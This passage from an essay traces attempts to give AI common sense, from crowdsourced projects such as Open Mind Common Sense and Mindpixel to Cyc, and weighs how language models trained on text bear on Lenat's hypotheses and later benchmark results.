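Other researchers kept Lenat's goal of collecting common sense but dropped his formal logic and trained staff. Open Mind Common Sense, which Push Singh and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab opened to the public in 2000, let anyone with a web browser contribute. Volunteers wrote short English sentences, often by completing a pattern such as "A hammer is for ...". The project had about 450,000 statements within roughly two years, whereas Cyc's staff had needed about 18 years to reach 1.5 million.

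A volunteer's English sentence was not equivalent to a Cyc assertion, because it had no defined terms, variables or microtheory for an inference engine to work with. Researchers at MIT later turned the volunteers' sentences into ConceptNet, a network of words and phrases linked by a small set of relations such as "used for" and "part of". ConceptNet was useful for finding related ideas, but nobody could derive much from it by strict logic because everyday wording is ambiguous. Saying what a hammer is "for", for example, could mean its usual purpose, an occasional use such as throwing, or that it is for sale.

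Chris McKinstry's Mindpixel, which also began in 2000, asked even less of contributors. Each submitted a statement that was either true or false and also had to judge other people's statements. McKinstry hoped to train a neural network on the results. The project collected about 1.4 million statements before it stopped in 2005, and he never built the mind he had planned.

In 2005 Cycorp tried something similar with FACTory, an online game. Players marked statements as true, false or nonsensical, or said they did not know, and the game scored them by how well they agreed with the majority. It never got past the test version and later shut down.

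These projects show that collecting simple facts was a smaller obstacle than Cyc's accounts made it seem, since volunteers would do it quickly and without pay. But having the facts did not produce a program that could use them, so Cyc's difficulty was not only that its staff entered knowledge too slowly. Extra contributors may also help less when the knowledge must be carefully structured. Lenat and Marcus (2023) reported in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* that when Cycorp experimented with larger teams, total output generally fell, partly because the work lost coherence. This result is at odds with the growth Lenat had expected from volunteers in 2001.

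### Common sense from text

The systems that acquired broad common sense got it in a way Lenat had ruled out. A language model begins as a large network of numbers with random values. A training program shows it text, has it predict the next word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right word more likely. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody enters the fact that dead people stay dead, but a model will predict most stories badly if it treats dead characters as likely to reappear alive.

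Lenat thought that statistics about words could not settle the meaning of his sentences about the police and the demonstrators. Researchers later collected sentences of this type as the Winograd Schema Challenge. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) recalls that Lenat was still proposing in 2019 that Cyc and Wolfram's software tackle the challenge together. By about 2020, language models answered roughly 90 percent of the original set correctly.

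Tests have become much harder since then. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) looked for elementary tasks that the best models still fail. It tested 18 models on 544 questions, in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the top five models answered between 96 and 98 percent correctly. When a group counted as correct only if a model answered every variant correctly in every run, the top five averaged 85.8 percent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. Part of that drop is expected, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time gets four independent tries in a row right only about 89 percent of the time. But the lower figure matters more to someone who has to rely on the answers.

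The exam includes only questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries, so the scores probably understate how well models do on everyday questions. It is also a narrow test of common sense, since only 16 of its 544 questions concern everyday physics and 8 concern cause and effect. SimpleBench, a set of over 200 written questions about space and time, social situations and verbal tricks, is closer to what Lenat had in mind. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7 percent on it. Its makers used to state that this beat every model, including one that scored 81.9 percent, but they have since crossed out the claim.

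Vision accounts for 73 percent of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front are not steaming. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 picture questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses. Yudkowsky's account of concepts would lead one to expect nearly the opposite. He thought that sentences about red balls were of little use to a program without a visual system, yet models handle such sentences better than pictures. But Kelly and colleagues found that letting a model reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. That fits Yudkowsky's view that seeing is a separate ability, which a program cannot replace with more statements about edges and colours.

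### What learning from text did to the three hypotheses

Lenat was wrong to claim that a program needs hand-entered common sense before it can learn by reading, since language models start with none and learn that way. His weaker claim, that learning takes place at the fringe of what one already knows, holds up better. A child picks up a new word from one or two examples, while an untrained model needs a vast amount of text to learn much. Lenat and Marcus estimated that the internet holds ten trillion sentences, and models train on some fraction of them. One percent would be 100 billion sentences, or a thousand for each of the 100 million assertions that Lenat thought a typical person knows. His 1987 sketch, which shows learning from language as very slow at first and later overtaking hand entry, has roughly the right shape. He did not foresee that a machine could get through the slow stage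 by processing huge amounts of text.

He also could not have taken this route in 1984, because neither the text nor the computers existed. Learning from text still worked poorly in the late 1990s, when Webmind tried it with what a small company could afford. Hand entry may have been a reasonable bet at the time, but it was a mistake to treat a limit of the period's computers as a general limit on learning.

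The success of language models supports the Knowledge Principle, because they perform well by having absorbed a great deal of knowledge. They also use it across subjects, as the Breadth Hypothesis recommended. But they store it as numerical values spread through a network, and nobody can read it off as a list of assertions. A system can therefore have a large part of common sense without an explicit logical language, an ontology or microtheories. This shows that CycL was unnecessary for these abilities, but it does not rule out that a better version of CycL could have supported them.

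The builders' hypothesis is harder to judge, because people designed the architecture of language models too. Nearly all of them use the transformer, a type of network designed in 2017. It is simple compared with Webmind: one kind of layer repeats dozens of times, without separate modules for reasoning, goals or causality. Training sets its billions of parameters, which nobody could tune by hand. Yudkowsky had rejected the idea that "a few simple principles and a lot of knowledge" would be enough, but that phrase describes a language model fairly well, provided the model learns the knowledge. He was right that the system had to form its own concepts, but he overestimated how much machinery people would have to design.

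Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that intelligence needs no control structure that was both sophisticated and unknown in 1987. They were perhaps half right, because the transformer was unknown then but is not very sophisticated.

Building current models still involves some handwork. Developers pay people to write sample answers and rate a model's output, and they connect models to search engines and other programs. This work corrects and extends a system that already handles language, whereas Cyc's staff had to supply the content first.

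Around 2000, a builder could argue that people had to design a mind in detail because simple learning systems had not worked. By the 2020s, these systems had gone well beyond anything the detailed designs had achieved. Their success removed that reason for designing a mind in detail by hand, but it does not prove that doing so is impossible.

### Lenat and Marcus on what the models lack

Lenat replied to this development in his last paper, written with Marcus in July 2023. They argued that language models learn to give answers that are plausible but not necessarily correct. ChatGPT had told them that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, but when they asked whether he dies during the play, it answered that there was no way to know. It also failed to answer correctly whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe. Lenat called these models brittle, the word he had used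 for expert systems in the 1980s.

Lenat and Marcus listed 16 things a trustworthy AI should be able to do. For example, it should explain its answers and trace them to their sources, weigh arguments on both sides, revise a conclusion when new facts arrive, keep track of what other people believe, and have a realistic idea of what it does not know. They thought the language models of 2023 struggled with most of the list. They described how Cyc handled several of these tasks but reported no test in which Cyc and a language model answered the same questions.

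They illustrated explanation by asking whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc assumes the person is not smiling and looks for a contradiction. A person's daughter is their child, and people love their children, so this person loves her. A first step is a significant accomplishment. People are happy when they find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant, and happy people smile. The person saw the step, so they found out and must be smiling, which contradicts the assumption. Anyone who doubts the answer can see each rule behind it.

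Lenat and Marcus called this an argument rather than a proof because all six rules have exceptions. If each rule held in 95 percent of cases, independently of the others, the chain would hold in about 74 percent. Cyc's advantage is that a reader can find the doubtful step, though its answer may be no more reliable than a model's.

Lenat had a more basic argument for entering knowledge by hand. Nobody bothers to write that people believe cats can breathe, so a model trained on text will not find the statement. He described such unstated knowledge as the white space around the ink. But a model doesn't need to see the fact stated to learn it. Stories in which cats pant, choke or drown only make sense if cats breathe and people know it, and training rewards a model for whatever helps it predict those stories. Current models' results on elementary questions suggest that a great deal of unwritten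 knowledge can be inferred from text in this way.

The complaint about reliability has held up better. Performance is far higher than in 2023, but the gap between 97 percent on one try and 86 percent on all of them is the kind of unevenness that worried Lenat and Marcus. Whether Cyc would do better is unknown, because Cycorp has not published results for Cyc on similar public tests.

Lenat and Marcus also conceded in the paper that Cyc's knowledge was often not deep or broad enough, that Cyc was slower than the chatbots, and that its command of English was "certainly not as good". They praised what English can express, but added in brackets that it perhaps could not express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. CycL was supposed to match the breadth of English, so it would presumably have the same gap. Yudkowsky's objection had been about the kind of knowledge in the cat example,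 and Dreyfus's about the kind in the can opener example.

### Joining models to formal knowledge

Lenat and Marcus concluded that a trustworthy general AI would have to combine Cyc's approach with language models. Cyc could check a model's statements and reject false ones. It could also derive millions or billions of common sense statements for models to train on. A model could translate English into CycL, which would at last let Cyc read.

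Lenat and Marcus tried using GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to translate English into Cyc's formal language. Their test question asked whether "you" had touched something blue in the French capital on a particular day in 2022. The result amazed Cyc's staff at first, but on inspection it described the date as touching the object and contained no term for "you". Lenat and Marcus still thought that repairing such output might take less work than having Cyc translate the English unaided.

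The plan creates a problem for Lenat's theory. He had always held that translating English into CycL takes common sense, which was why Cyc needed so much of it before it could read. He also held that neural networks lack common sense. If both claims were true, a language model would be unsuited to the translation. But a model that can do it has much of what Cyc was meant to supply, and the remaining reason to use Cyc is that it could check and explain the results.

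Lenat and Marcus described one project that divided the work in this way. Cycorp and the Cleveland Clinic had data on patients' genes and diseases, in which statistical methods found many unreliable correlations. For each correlation, Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain it, from a mutation through a protein and a series of reactions to, say, early osteoporosis. Such a chain usually implied something else that researchers could check against the records, such as slightly raised vitamin D in the patient. This is an attractive use of explicit reasoning, but Lenat and Marcus gave no figures for how often the explanations held up.

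Some later work kept the 16 requirements but dropped Cyc. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) agrees that language models need an explicit reasoner beside them, but objects that Cyc is proprietary and complex. It proposes a logic program called s(CASP), which works backwards from a question using a few mechanisms instead of Cyc's thousand or more modules. The paper also adds two requirements, detecting inconsistencies and reasoning about alternative worlds. The proposal keeps Lenat's goal of auditable answers but not his conviction that someone must first write down all of common sense.

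The most successful combination of learning systems and hand-written formal knowledge so far is in mathematics. Kelly and colleagues mention a formalisation of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step of a proof. A model can propose steps freely because the checker rejects the bad ones. Lean also depends on a large library of definitions and theorems that volunteers and researchers have spent years writing, so a formal knowledge base written by people can be extremely valuable to a learning system. But mathematical statements have exact meanings and no exceptions, unlike everyday knowledge, and no comparable program can check everyday claims, such as whether a parent is smiling.

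### Later verdicts

Most of the field had reached a judgment on Cyc long before Lenat's last paper. Davis wrote in 2016 that the AI community regarded Cyc as a very elaborate failure, and that this view was common even among specialists in knowledge representation. He suggested that Cycorp choose a task of its own on which Cyc clearly excelled, because anyone asked what interesting thing people had done with Cyc was "largely at a loss for an answer".

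Yuxi Liu went through the project's archives and published a long history in 2025. *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) reprints the history's summary, which states that Lenat's quest to build general intelligence by scaling up symbolic logic "has failed" and that the breakthrough he kept predicting never came. Two years earlier, Lenat and Marcus had written that Cyc was advanced enough for practical use and was already in use. The two accounts are compatible. Liu judges Cyc by its 1984 goal, and by that standard the verdict is hard to dispute, although the company behind Cyc did succeed in staying in business for decades.

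Wolfram agreed wholeheartedly with Lenat's premise that an AI needs a great deal of knowledge of the world, and thought the open questions were how to encode and use it. Language models have since borne out the premise, but they encode knowledge by learning it from text, an approach Lenat spent his career opposing.

People have also revisited the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero favoured his side, because it had succeeded with a fairly simple architecture and no human games. Hanson replied that one program for one board game was little evidence about AI in general. In 2023 the blogger 1a3orn scored the debate prediction by prediction and gave Yudkowsky the point on Cyc. That seems right, since Hanson had thought Cyc was promising and had expected programs to use its contents long before they could use ordinary writing.

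Hanson did better in predicting that content would matter, though he was wrong about where it would come from. Language models owe much of their ability to the quantity of human writing they train on, and AlphaGo Zero, which needed none, learned only to play Go.
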